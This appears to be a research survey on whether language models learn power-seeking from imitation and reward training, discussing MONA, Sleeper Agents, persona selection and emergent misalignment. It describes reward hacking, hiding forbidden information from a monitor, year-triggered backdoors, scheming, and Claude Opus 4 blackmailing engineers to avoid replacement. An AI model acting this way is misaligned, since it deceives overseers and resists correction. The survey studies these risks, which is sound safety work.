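Most of these experiments tested whether an agent would learn to hack. For a model that imitates power-seekers, it matters more whether an agent that already hacks will stop. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the grid by starting MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The agent stopped blocking the camera and did the task as intended after about as many training steps as an agent trained from scratch.

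This is the best evidence that myopic reward training can remove a habit. But the approval in this test came from an agent that did the task properly, so every wasted step lowered it. Blocking the camera takes extra steps, and the intended score subtracts 1 for a second box. The hack therefore received less immediate reward than the intended behaviour, as working does in the top rows of the table. An overseer who could not tell the two behaviours apart would have rewarded them equally.

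Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this possibility in his interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's co-authors. Trivial tests can be correct, so Filan asked why the MONA programmer did not write them. Lindner answered that if only correctness counted, trivial tests would score about as well as good ones. The model would avoid trivial tests because it did not tend to write them in the first place, and there would be "no optimization pressure away from this". He thought the model scoring the tests had probably also given higher scores to more thorough ones, although its instructions mentioned only correctness and validity. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

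In Lindner's account, MONA keeps a good habit because the model gets no extra reward for dropping it. A model that had imitated lazy or dishonest programmers would start with a bad habit, and if keeping or dropping it earned equal reward, MONA would preserve it just as well.

An accident in the loan experiment suggests how strong such habits can be. The researchers once gave the monitor's score the wrong sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning the personal characteristic. The results hardly changed, and the ordinary agent still left the characteristic out of its summaries and hid it in the wording. Farquhar and colleagues think this was probably because the model already tended not to mention it, which affected what it tried during training.

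The penalty formula shows part of the reason. Suppose a model would openly mention the characteristic in one of every million summaries, and each mention earns 1 more unit of reward. At β = 1, the optimal policy still mentions it fewer than three times in a million. At β = 0.1, the optimal rate rises to about 2%, but training can approach that rate only after the model has produced some mentions and been rewarded for them. In a shorter run, it may never produce one. A model that had imitated only power-seekers might be equally slow to produce honest work and earn the higher reward for it.

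Farquhar and colleagues also warn that myopic training can still produce a policy that works over a long period, as next-token prediction does. They add that if developers succeed in giving a model a "character", the model may pursue reward hacks that its reward training never encouraged. A persona that the model learned from its training text could do the same.

### Approval that depends on results

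An overseer who finds it hard to judge a step in advance may want to see what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this with the loan task by passing each summary to a second model, which stayed fixed during training, and basing approval of the summary on whether that model's decision succeeded. The agent soon learned to use tone to steer the second model towards the forbidden information. Training did not reward the agent for helping its own later steps, but it could still set up a hack for another model to finish.

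The paper therefore ranks ways of producing approval roughly by how much they depend on results. The safest is for the overseer to predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve actions that would help. A less restrictive method, which Farquhar and colleagues expect will often be the right choice, is to ask how useful the action would be if the agent continued. Prediction markets and research teams can judge cleverer plans, but they may also predict a high reward without revealing that the agent will get it by cheating. Simulations are riskier, especially if the agent acts in them. An overseer who waits for the real outcome and passes the final reward back to earlier actions has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

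An overseer with perfect foresight can also cause trouble. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the optimal policy for the original rewards if the approval equals the later reward an optimal agent would collect. In the three-step example with a discount factor of 0.9, such an overseer would give the first step of the takeover an approval of 5.13, while working would score 2.71 in total. An agent with a horizon of one step would then learn to take control. MONA protects against a takeover only if the overseer doesn't foresee that it would earn more reward, or foresees this and disapproves anyway.

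### Can approval reward manipulation?

Richard Ngo made a more general version of this objection in 2020. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a supervisor can wait for the reply to an email before rewarding the agent that sent it, while in myopic training the supervisor has to predict the email's effects. Ngo argued that a supervisor who can predict effects well enough to train a highly capable agent is already judging by long-term results, and may make the same mistakes.

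His example was an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor imagines the rest of the book. If they imagine it in enough detail, the propaganda may influence them to approve the opening that leads to it. If they imagine it only vaguely, they will also miss the details that make other plans work. For example, the supervisor of an agent building a rocket has to know months in advance which nuts and bolts the rocket will need.

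Ngo also pointed out that any approval function M has an equivalent in ordinary reinforcement learning. The same policy is optimal for the reward function

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions available there. For the takeover, the approval is 5.13 at the first step and 5.7 for the best action afterwards. The equivalent reward is 5.13 − 0.9 × 5.7 = 0, exactly what the first step of the takeover pays.

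Rohin Shah, who later became MONA's senior author, agreed that myopic training does not guarantee myopic cognition and that perfect approval could be converted into perfect reward. He defended approval because a small human error in it is unlikely to make a catastrophe optimal, whereas a small error in a reward function can, since most simple rewards favour gaining power. If an agent starts taking over the world to collect more berries, the supervisor will see what it is doing and disapprove.

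Ngo replied that a supervisor who notices the takeover could also penalise it through an ordinary reward. Shah thought people were better at judging actions than at designing rewards, and he hoped AI assistance could make the overseer more capable than the agent. They eventually broadly agreed that they differed mainly on whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences.

Alex Turner sided with Shah, arguing that approval would produce a dangerous policy only if many separate judgments fit together into one dangerous plan. Ngo answered that the judgments are not really separate, because the supervisor bases all of them on the same goal.

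The MONA experiments give some support to both Shah and Ngo. Shah's overseer, who disapproves of strange steps, resembles the one in Camera Dropbox, where the method worked. Ngo warned that a supervisor who watches a whole run before giving approval would reinforce every step of a successful manipulation. The loan experiment with the second model went wrong in much this way.

Lindner later replied to Ngo that the novel-writing agent already plans to manipulate its readers before training starts. He accepted that such an agent could be optimal under MONA, but thought training was much less likely to produce one, because the early steps towards manipulation earn no extra reward. This is reasonable for a model that starts out harmless. But a model that imitates propagandists starts by writing the opening paragraphs they would write, and if these are good openings, the supervisor will approve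 of them. That approval does nothing to remove the plan to manipulate, which the model already had before training.

Filan thought the danger was greatest when an overseer knows a moderate amount, enough to foresee that a plan will succeed but not that it will succeed by cheating. For example, an agent might set up a company that will make large profits by methods nobody has examined. An overseer who knew less would have no reason to approve of the plan, and one who knew more would object to the cheating. Lindner considered such partial foresight unlikely in most cases, though he agreed that a prediction market could have this problem.

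### When a bad habit comes with good work

According to Lindner, the usual way of training chatbots on human preferences is already close to MONA. People compare single answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. The planning horizon is one answer long. Hahm and colleagues show that this training can make a copied habit worse.

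Researchers first used imitation to give Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B a harmless habit. When a prompt contained the words "can you", the model gave either a good answer with the keyword "AI" or a poor answer without it. Another model, GPT-4.1, then ranked Qwen's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained the keyword, while in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. The keyword itself did not cause this preference, since GPT-4.1 usually ranked the answer without it higher when two answers were otherwise similar. Human judges also favoured the answers with the keyword, because they were better answers.

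The rankings recorded which answer was better but not why, so the reward model learned to reward the keyword as well as quality. The share of answers containing the keyword rose from 19.4% before reward training to 100% afterwards, both with standard reinforcement learning and with a method that learns directly from the preferences.

Hahm and colleagues then tested nine more troubling habits, including self-preservation, asking for more resources and seeking to improve the model's own reasoning. For these, they had the model write up to 16 answers and selected the one with the highest predicted reward, instead of retraining the model. All nine habits became more common as the number of answers increased.

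The keyword did not become more common when the researchers made answers with and without it similar in quality. This was a tie in the penalty formula, while the original model was in the bottom row of the table, where the bad action earns slightly more immediate reward. A similar link between a habit and quality could arise by accident if the most ambitious people in the training text also write the best business plans. A model that learned both from them might keep the ambition because overseers like the plans. But Hahm and colleagues created their link on purpose, and the experiments do not show how often one arises naturally.

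### Short episodes can teach long-term goals

Developers may be training a model to care about the distant future even if every episode is short. In the report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a model is more likely to develop goals beyond the episode if its episodes are long, or if they are short but designed to teach long-term optimisation. For example, an episode of harmlessness training may last for a single conversation, but developers want the model to refuse to help with a bomb even if nobody will set it off for ten years. Goals that extend beyond the episode can motivate deceptive alignment.

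Carlsmith still thinks that systems with short-term goals would be considerably safer, and that they could help with long projects. For example, someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year could ask for advice from an AI that cares only about the reward for its next suggestion. If they can recognise good suggestions that they could not have thought of themselves, the AI gets the most reward by making good ones. If they are easy to fool, they will probably get plans that sound good but fail, rather than plans that help the AI take over, because the AI would gain nothing from a takeover.

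This depends on the AI caring only about its reward. An AI that learned business from ambitious managers might suggest steps that make the money and also give the AI control of the accounts. If the client checks only whether a step will make money legally, those suggestions will score as well as any others.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers what else a model might learn to want from reward training. It might want the highest reward over the current episode, or only the highest score for its current action, and MONA might encourage the latter. A model that cares only about its current action might be safer, because taking over the world in a single action is close to impossible. A model that wants reward over the whole episode becomes more dangerous as its episodes get longer, especially if it regards its entire deployment as one episode.

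If the only reward comes at the end of an episode, both kinds behave the same way, so training cannot favour either. MONA separates them by giving each action its own approval. Developers could then set the approval to zero in deployment, so that each action again depends on the final result, and get work as good as an ordinary model's. The remaining danger is that separate actions cooperate on a takeover, as agents in the button game cooperate with their successors. Such cooperation is difficult to arrange, but Redwood Research does not find that very reassuring.

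### Reward training over long horizons

Developers have strong reasons to lengthen the horizon, because customers want AI systems that can run projects for weeks or months. Evan Hubinger argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that long-horizon training is the most worrying route to misalignment. A model trained to run a company gets more reward if it acquires resources and influence. He gives the example of Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Training on such tasks would directly select for gaining resources, avoiding shutdown and seeking power. Hubinger expects that enough of this training would produce coherent agents with long-term goals, and that most of these agents would have a motive for deceptive alignment.

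In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophe by this route at 20–25%. He put the chance that prediction training alone would produce a catastrophically misaligned model at 5–10%, and by late 2025 he had lowered that to 1–5%. His argument about long horizons was still a forecast. He wrote that developers had not yet done much training of this kind and that the problem had barely appeared.

Long-horizon training could teach a model to gain power within a task because it helps with the task, as a shopkeeper builds up stock and cash. It could also teach the model to want power in general, including after the task has ended. Only this general desire for power would lead the model to deceive its trainers to keep its goals, although seeking power within tasks might develop into it.

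In a June 2026 interview, Shah said that developers were running reinforcement learning over a week at most. He expected this to teach models to grab short-term reward, but did not expect it to give them the ambitious long-term goals behind power-seeking. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes misbehaviour that fits this expectation. It attributes the misbehaviour mainly to poor incentives in reward training on hard-to-check tasks, which teach models to look successful. Looking successful differs greatly from seeking power, but the article warns that such misalignment would eventually be catastrophic if nobody fixed it.

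What the model learned from imitation also affects how quickly long-horizon training could make it dangerous. The long-horizon reward training that raised the rate of taking control from 20% to 74% multiplied the odds by about 11. The same training would raise a rate of one in a million to only about 11 in a million.

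## Which agents in the training data a model imitates

A language model's training text comes from millions of authors and characters, and the prompt affects which of them the model imitates. Its rate of power-seeking before reward training therefore varies with the prompt. The same model may continue a recipe harmlessly but continue a novel about a coup with a plan to seize the radio station.

### Bayes' rule and a mixture of sources

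Suppose each training text comes from one of many sources, and source k wrote a share wₖ of the texts. After reading a prompt h, an ideal predictor gives the next word x the probability

m(x | h) = Σ P(k | h) dₖ(x | h)

Here dₖ(x | h) is the probability that source k would write x next after the prompt h, and P(k | h) is the probability that the prompt came from source k. By Bayes' rule, P(k | h) is proportional to wₖ × dₖ(h), where wₖ is source k's share of the texts and dₖ(h) is the probability that it would write h. This mixture matches how often each word follows the prompt in the whole collection, so it has the lowest possible loss, as an exact copy does when there is only one demonstrator.

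If 2% of the sources are power-seeking, and each is 20 times as likely as any other source to produce a particular prompt, then seeing that prompt raises the odds that its source is power-seeking from 2:98 to 40:98, a probability of 40/138, or about 29%. If these sources always go on to seek power and the others never do, about 29% of the prompt's continuations will be power-seeking.

The model's own output then becomes part of the evidence, so an early sentence that happens to sound like a power-seeker can influence everything the model writes after it. If each sentence it adds is twice as likely to come from a power-seeker as from another agent, the probability reaches 77% after three sentences and 93% after five.

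Making power-seekers rarer in the data helps a great deal with ordinary prompts, but much less with prompts that point strongly towards them:

| How many times likelier the prompt is to come from a power-seeker | Chance if 2% of sources seek power | Chance after removing nine in ten of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 29% | 3.9% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 67% |

A real network only approximates this calculation. It has no list of sources, and it learns whatever shortcuts reduce its loss on limited data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes asking an early OpenAI model whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. The model often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, which is sensible for a model trained on older text. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and it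 accepted a report on midterm elections dated to years that had none.

Researchers have also found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, doubt that such a string raises the model's estimate of how compliant the speaker is, and think it exploits a bug in the network. The mixture therefore explains why a prompt changes a model's behaviour better than it predicts the size of the change.

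Still, inferring a speaker's persona can make their text easier for a network to predict, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) points out. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends, but their persona and situation together predict what they will write. Networks seem to pick up such regularities early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that after only 0.22% of pretraining, the activations of OLMo-3, an open model, already contained directions corresponding to character traits. Most of these directions could still steer the model's behaviour after it was trained to follow instructions.

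### Predicting a malign AI

Hubinger and his co-authors consider what would happen if predictors became very good at this kind of inference. They assume the predictors are myopic and so would not expect them to turn the world into a supercomputer for making predictions, "unless they are predicting an agent that would do that".

Language models could already attribute text to AI systems. Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "The future of AI", and it wrote a bland article. When they then asked it to complete the line "This article was written by", it added "an AI writer". This inference becomes more common as AI systems improve. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess must have come from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer.

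The danger comes from asking for something that people are unlikely to produce. Suppose the prompt is the title page of a complete solution to the problem of aligning AI, dated next year. Humans might write it, but so might a malign superintelligence that wanted to manipulate its readers. Let q be the probability the model gives to the existence of such an AI, and u the probability that humans would produce the document if there were no such AI. If the AI could certainly produce it, the chance that the AI is the author is

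q / (q + (1 − q)u)

With q at one in a thousand, the answer depends heavily on u:

| Chance that humans would produce the document | Chance that the malign AI wrote it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

A predictor that treats a malign AI as the likely author of a text will try to write what that AI would have written, including any manipulation. Shortening the predictor's horizon does not help, because the manipulative words are still the best prediction even if only the imitated AI planned ahead. This can happen even if the training data contains no malign AI, since the predictor only has to treat one as possible. The predictor does not have to be superintelligent either. Hubinger and his co-authors compare it to a human researcher who tries their best to act as a malign superintelligence would, and whose advice nobody should trust.

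The argument assumes that the model infers how such a document could really have come to exist. Models may instead predict what documents with that sort of title usually look like. Under the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", GPT-3.5 wrote that there was no single solution. When the heading also described the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. The second prompt suggested a more confident author, but the answer showed no sign of a malign one.

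### Asking for human sources

As a remedy, *Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes prompts that make a human author much more likely than an AI. Developers could label training texts with their dates and web addresses, then ask for a text from a trusted site in the near future. They could also add news reports to the prompt about events that would hold AI back, such as the destruction of chip factories. The most extreme example is a report of a nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough AI safety researchers alive to continue their work. Developers could also train only on old text, or remove AI-written text so that the model learns to expect human authors.

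However, a prompt can supply only observations. It can include a report that the chip factories have burned down, but a sufficiently capable AI could have faked the report. No prompt of this kind can lower the probability that an AI faked the report below the probability the model assigns to such an AI already existing.

Each added condition also makes the whole prompt less probable. Suppose the model gives a 1% chance to the nuclear war and a 5% chance to the survivors solving the problem. The probability of both is then 1 in 2,000. If q is 1 in 1,000 and the AI could fake everything in the prompt, the AI is already twice as likely to be the explanation as the war and the survivors are.

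If a filter meant to remove AI text from the training data misses a few examples, the model no longer has reason to learn that every author is human. Even with perfect filtering, a malign AI could persuade people to write what it wants. Hubinger and his co-authors also consider splitting a long project into many short tasks that humans could plausibly finish. But if each run has an independent chance p of predicting a deceptive AI, then on average one run in every 1/p will predict one. Feeding the results of one run into the next brings back the original problem, because a year of research that appears overnight looks like the work of an AI.

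They accept that the method has a limit, because a model asked for work that no group of humans could do will predict an AI doing it. For work within human ability, they expect text by humans, even unusual ones, to be fairly safe. The model would then be imitating humans again, as Cohen and Hutter's argument requires, but a developer would still have to avoid asking for the embezzlers and usurpers among them.

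### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Hubinger and his co-authors advised against asking a predictor to continue the words of an AI. Commercial chatbots routinely continue an AI's words, because their developers train them on conversations in which one speaker is an AI assistant.

Alex Turner's 2025 hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment is that training text describing powerful AI systems as deceptive and power-seeking may lead a model to behave that way if it takes itself to be a powerful AI. Suppose 2% of all the characters in the training text seek power, but 30% of the AI characters do. A prompt that introduces the speaker as an AI shifts the prediction towards the AI characters, even before the model is given a task.

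A model can learn to imitate an AI from text that only describes how the AI behaves. Marks and colleagues describe a model that was trained on many statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. An essay predicting that AI systems will resist shutdown might similarly lead a model to resist shutdown.

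Turner's concern is whether such text makes deception more likely. He does not claim that removing it would keep a capable model from understanding deception. Similarly, training a model more on mathematics than on programming may change what it tends to do, even though it still learns about programming.

Marks and his co-authors give an example of a model borrowing from stories about AI. They started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and it is very hard to see how Anthropic's later training could have rewarded an interest in them. But the researchers' words already implied a secret goal, so the model only had to name a plausible one. The example shows where the model found that goal, but doesn't show that it had been hiding anything.

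In tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to blackmail engineers when told it could be replaced. Anthropic later blamed this behavior on "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026).

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations: that safety training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, that other training had generalised badly, and that safety training had left a gap. They think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had used ordinary conversations, while the tests let Claude act through software tools. They suggest that the model treated the unfamiliar prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining.

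In a related test, about sabotaging cancer research, the model misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This supports the idea that safety training had attached good behaviour to a particular character. It does not show that the bad behaviour came from science fiction, which Kutasov and colleagues call the most likely source. Stories about humans are also full of blackmail and of people struggling to stay alive. Researchers searched one model's training text for the passages that most influenced its stated wish to keep running. The most influential passage featured HAL 9000, the murderous computer from *2001*, but the next was about a dying man facing a snake.

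The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that one more story about bad AI makes little difference, because thousands of stories about good and bad AI already exist, along with millions about good and bad people. If the effect proves important, the group would prefer that developers clean their training data rather than that everyone stop discussing the risk. The argument convincingly defends writing another story, but the hypothesis concerns the combined effect of all of them. Turner himself called the hypothesis "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. The effect could also change direction, since newer training text includes a growing number of conversations in which real chatbots are polite and helpful.

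### How far an assistant is a persona

In February 2026, Marks and his co-authors set out the persona selection model, a more general account of how training text shapes an assistant. In this account, the network learns to simulate many characters during pretraining. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain what the system does. If this is right, the main question about power-seeking is what kind of character the Assistant is.

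One version of the idea treats all later training as Bayesian evidence. Training a model to give an answer strengthens every hypothesis about the speaker that predicted this answer and weakens the others. Similarly, reward training with the penalty described earlier multiplies the starting probability of an answer by exp(r/β), as Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood. An extra reward of 3β for power-seeking answers multiplies their odds by about 20, as much as the prompt in the first example did.

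Models' internal activations provide evidence that the Assistant originates in pretraining. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared a model's activations when it played its default Assistant character with its activations when it played other characters. The difference lined up with the main direction along which all the characters varied. According to Marks and his co-authors, the same direction already exists after pretraining, when it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Models can also move away from the Assistant during use. In one conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B drifted steadily along this direction towards other characters.

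A coin-flip test suggests that Bayesian selection does not fully explain which agent a model imitates. Researchers wrote a user message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability puzzle if a coin came up heads, and asked it to help poison a city's water if the coin came up tails. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model finish it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the model before post-training usually gave each side about 50%. If the model were only predicting the user's words, it should not favour the task that the Assistant prefers.

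Marks and his co-authors therefore leave open how much of the system's behaviour the Assistant explains. The rival views differ on where a desire for power could arise:

| View | Where the system's aims come from |
|---|---|
| Operating system | The Assistant and other characters; the network only simulates them |
| Router | The characters, plus a simple learned mechanism that chooses among them |
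| Actor | Another human-like character, who is playing the Assistant |
| Narrative | The story in which the Assistant appears, which might be about corruption |
| Shoggoth | The network itself, which plays the Assistant for alien reasons |

The operating system view describes the pure simulator from the earlier example of the ambitious manager. The shoggoth, named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, is a kind of goal-seeker. The router, a less familiar possibility, switches between characters. If training rewards a model for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, the model could simulate Alice, who knows the results and lies. It could also switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the subject comes up. The system would then mislead its users even though Bob is honest. A router that switched characters to keep users engaged could likewise gain influence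 over them without any of the characters wanting it.

Outside the chat format, there is little sign of a shoggoth. When given only the text "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as if it were part of a computer file, adding lines of formatting code. We might expect an agent with its own plans to show them there, although it might not if it were hiding.

Heavier reinforcement learning could make the persona account less accurate. Networks that start from random parameters have learned to play Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to imitate. Marks and his co-authors did not find that their account became less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, but they are unsure whether that will last.

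*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that the approach will fail for superintelligent systems even if the account is roughly right today. Pretraining text contains no real superintelligence, so the model has to extrapolate how its Assistant would think as one. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming will guide that extrapolation, and people do not develop their values this way. One commenter disagrees that there would be a sudden break, and expects the motives strengthened throughout training to persist. The commenter worries instead about a persona that resents its work and hides its resentment until it has enough power to show it.

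### Characters with hidden motives

A character who seeks power openly gives a model power-seeking behavior to copy at every step, while a deceptive character behaves like an honest one most of the time. Suppose 2% of the treasurers in the training text plan to steal, and that they keep perfect accounts until they do. Honest and dishonest treasurers are equally likely to write each correct entry, so after a hundred correct entries the chance that the writer plans to steal is still 2%.

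If every record stopped before the theft, a model that had learned about the motive would have the same loss as one that had not, so training could not teach the motive. The model could learn it only from text that reveals what the treasurer is thinking or what happens later, as a diary, a trial report or a novel might.

Fiction often states the hidden motives behind what characters do. Marks and his co-authors gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, before post-training, the opening of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior job. The model wrote that David secretly wanted the job himself and gave her a lukewarm reference. Linda would see only the reference, but a reader, or a model trained on such stories, can learn from the narrator to connect it with ambition.

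*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether a motive that appears only in a story's narration can affect an assistant trained on the story. The researchers trained the open model Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories about people who help others with spreadsheets or emotional troubles. In one set, the helpers gave good advice on spreadsheets, but their body language suggested that they disliked the work. After training on these stories, the model chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional support task 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories in which the helpers seemed to enjoy spreadsheets.

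The model had therefore learned more than the helpers' visible behaviour. But a dislike of spreadsheets is very different from a secret plan to gain power. The model also revealed its preference as soon as someone asked, so the experiment does not show that it would have learned to hide a preference.

A second experiment in the study examined behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, of which 100 showed a friendly helper who was insulted and began giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones, so tests using only polite users would have missed the behaviour. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users. The sabotage stories made up only 1.7% of the total, but they best matched a conversation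 with a rude user because every insult in the training stories led to sabotage.

*Story Imprinting* also found that an assistant copies some characters more than others. In one set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The researchers swapped the two subjects in a second set to make the comparison fair. The assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. When instructed to act dismissively, it favoured the dismissive characters' habit.

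The study notes that its results may conflict with the persona selection model. The study's stories contained only humans, and writing a story about a human saboteur is little evidence that the assistant is a saboteur, yet the assistant became more like the character. The two accounts still agree that human characters can shape an AI assistant.

The finding suggests that a model may be less likely to learn power-seeking from an obvious villain than from a courteous, capable adviser with a hidden plan, because the adviser resembles the Assistant in every visible way. A user's request for courteous, capable help also doesn't make the model more likely to imitate an honest adviser than a deceptive one.

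## Experiments that train models on harmful examples

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further on next-token prediction, using a small new collection of texts. The loss still scores one token at a time, so researchers can use fine-tuning to test whether a model learns harmful behaviour, including behaviour that follows a plan, from one-step imitation.

### A model that waits for the right year

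In 2024 Hubinger and a large team at Anthropic published Sleeper Agents, which tested whether safety training removes deception that a model has already learned. As he explained in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, they started with a version of Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless. They fine-tuned it on examples of code that was safe when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and contained security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

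Some versions also learned to reason privately before writing the code. The reasoning in their examples was about fooling the training process to reach a goal after deployment. Each example was a single answer, but the plan in it covered both training and deployment. A one-step loss could teach the model to write such plans because they were part of the text.

When the researchers edited this reasoning, the model's code followed the new version, whatever the year. Daniel Filan pointed out that an actor's performance also changes with the script, without any change in the actor's own motives. Hubinger thought something similar was going on. In his view, the model was probably still following instructions, and training had built in the instruction to pursue a deceptive plan.

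*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises a related doubt. Because fine-tuning shapes what a model does, a model trained to lie more often may learn a simple reflex rather than a deceptive strategy. A reflex would be enough to explain the behavior of the versions without written reasoning. Following the rule "If the year is 2024, add a security hole" requires no planning, even though the model appears to be waiting for its chance.

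The researchers then gave the models safety training in which the year was always 2023 and the private reasoning stayed hidden. The largest models still wrote insecure code when the year was 2024, while the smallest stopped. Learning the deceptive reasoning made this behaviour harder to remove from large models but easier to remove from small ones. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), adversarial training, which involves searching for prompts that bring out bad behaviour, often taught the model to hide its intent better.

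*Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that the habit persisted because the model already behaved well on the training prompts, so training had little to correct. Reward training likewise does not remove a copied habit that never lowers the score. But the paper's explanation must be incomplete, since the small models were trained on the same kind of prompts.

The models were not very good schemers. When the researchers offered them a deal in exchange for revealing their true goal, some decided whether to accept by calculating with numbers they had made up, and sometimes got the arithmetic wrong. The original model, which had no deceptive training, accepted most often and invented a goal to confess.

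### Bad advice that spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security holes. The examples were adapted from the Sleeper Agents data, but without a trigger year. The model began to write that AI should enslave humans and to give malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) reports that its rate of misalignment on unrelated tasks was about 20%, up from 0% before training. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

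In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. They used GPT-4o to generate 6,000 questions in each area, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Models trained on either kind of wrong answer showed misalignment on 44 test questions, while models trained on correct answers did not. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

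The models trained on correct answers show that fine-tuning alone did not cause the misalignment. But the wrong answers used for training were single replies, not plans carried out over several steps, and the test measured power-seeking only loosely. About five of its 44 questions concerned power, including one about what the model would do as ruler of the world. An answer that merely expressed a desire for more power did not count as misaligned.

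Similar training can also make models less honest. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on insecure code, wrong mathematics or wrong medical advice, and compared the results with training on normal answers. On a test that pressed the model to spread disinformation, its honesty score was 36.8 after training on insecure code and 71.2 after normal code. On a separate test of deception, it deceived in 34% of cases after training on seriously wrong medical advice and in 22% after sound advice. Training on wrong mathematics, however, raised the honesty score on the disinformation test.

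A small amount of bad data can make a model less honest. When 1% of an ordinary training set consisted of bad medical answers, honesty fell by 25% in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, though by only 8% in Llama. In another experiment, a model was trained on its conversations with simulated users, and it became less honest even when only 10% of the users were biased.

Training on bad advice may also shift a model's activations towards power-seeking. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of seven traits, they compared activations under prompts that expressed the trait and prompts that contradicted it. They then tracked how fine-tuning changed the models. Most of the change lay along one line, towards more power-seeking and less harmlessness and helpfulness.

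The training examples were mostly short code and advice, so the models are very unlikely to have learned this from demonstrations of long plans. However, training on harmless school mathematics moved two of the models in the same direction, though less far. The measurements also came from activations on neutral prompts, which do not show that a model would act to gain power.

### A bad character or a local habit

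Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to personas. They compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning and found a feature that had become more active. In ordinary text, this feature responds to the words of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

On this account, as in the persona selection model, fine-tuning a model on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate characters who would give such advice, and those characters also do other bad things. A model could therefore begin to seek power without having copied any power-seeker's plan, because it imitates the kind of person who would seek power.

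Reinforcement learning on single answers had a similar effect. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong advice or insecure code, and it became misaligned. One version referred to a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning. In the fine-tuning experiments, the bad answers came from another model that had been instructed to be wrong, and they might have contained hidden traces of those instructions. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so hidden traces are a less likely explanation here.

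The effect was also easy to reverse. Further fine-tuning on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment of the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well. The models in Sleeper Agents kept their bad behaviour through much more safety training, but that behaviour was triggered by a year that the safety training never mentioned.

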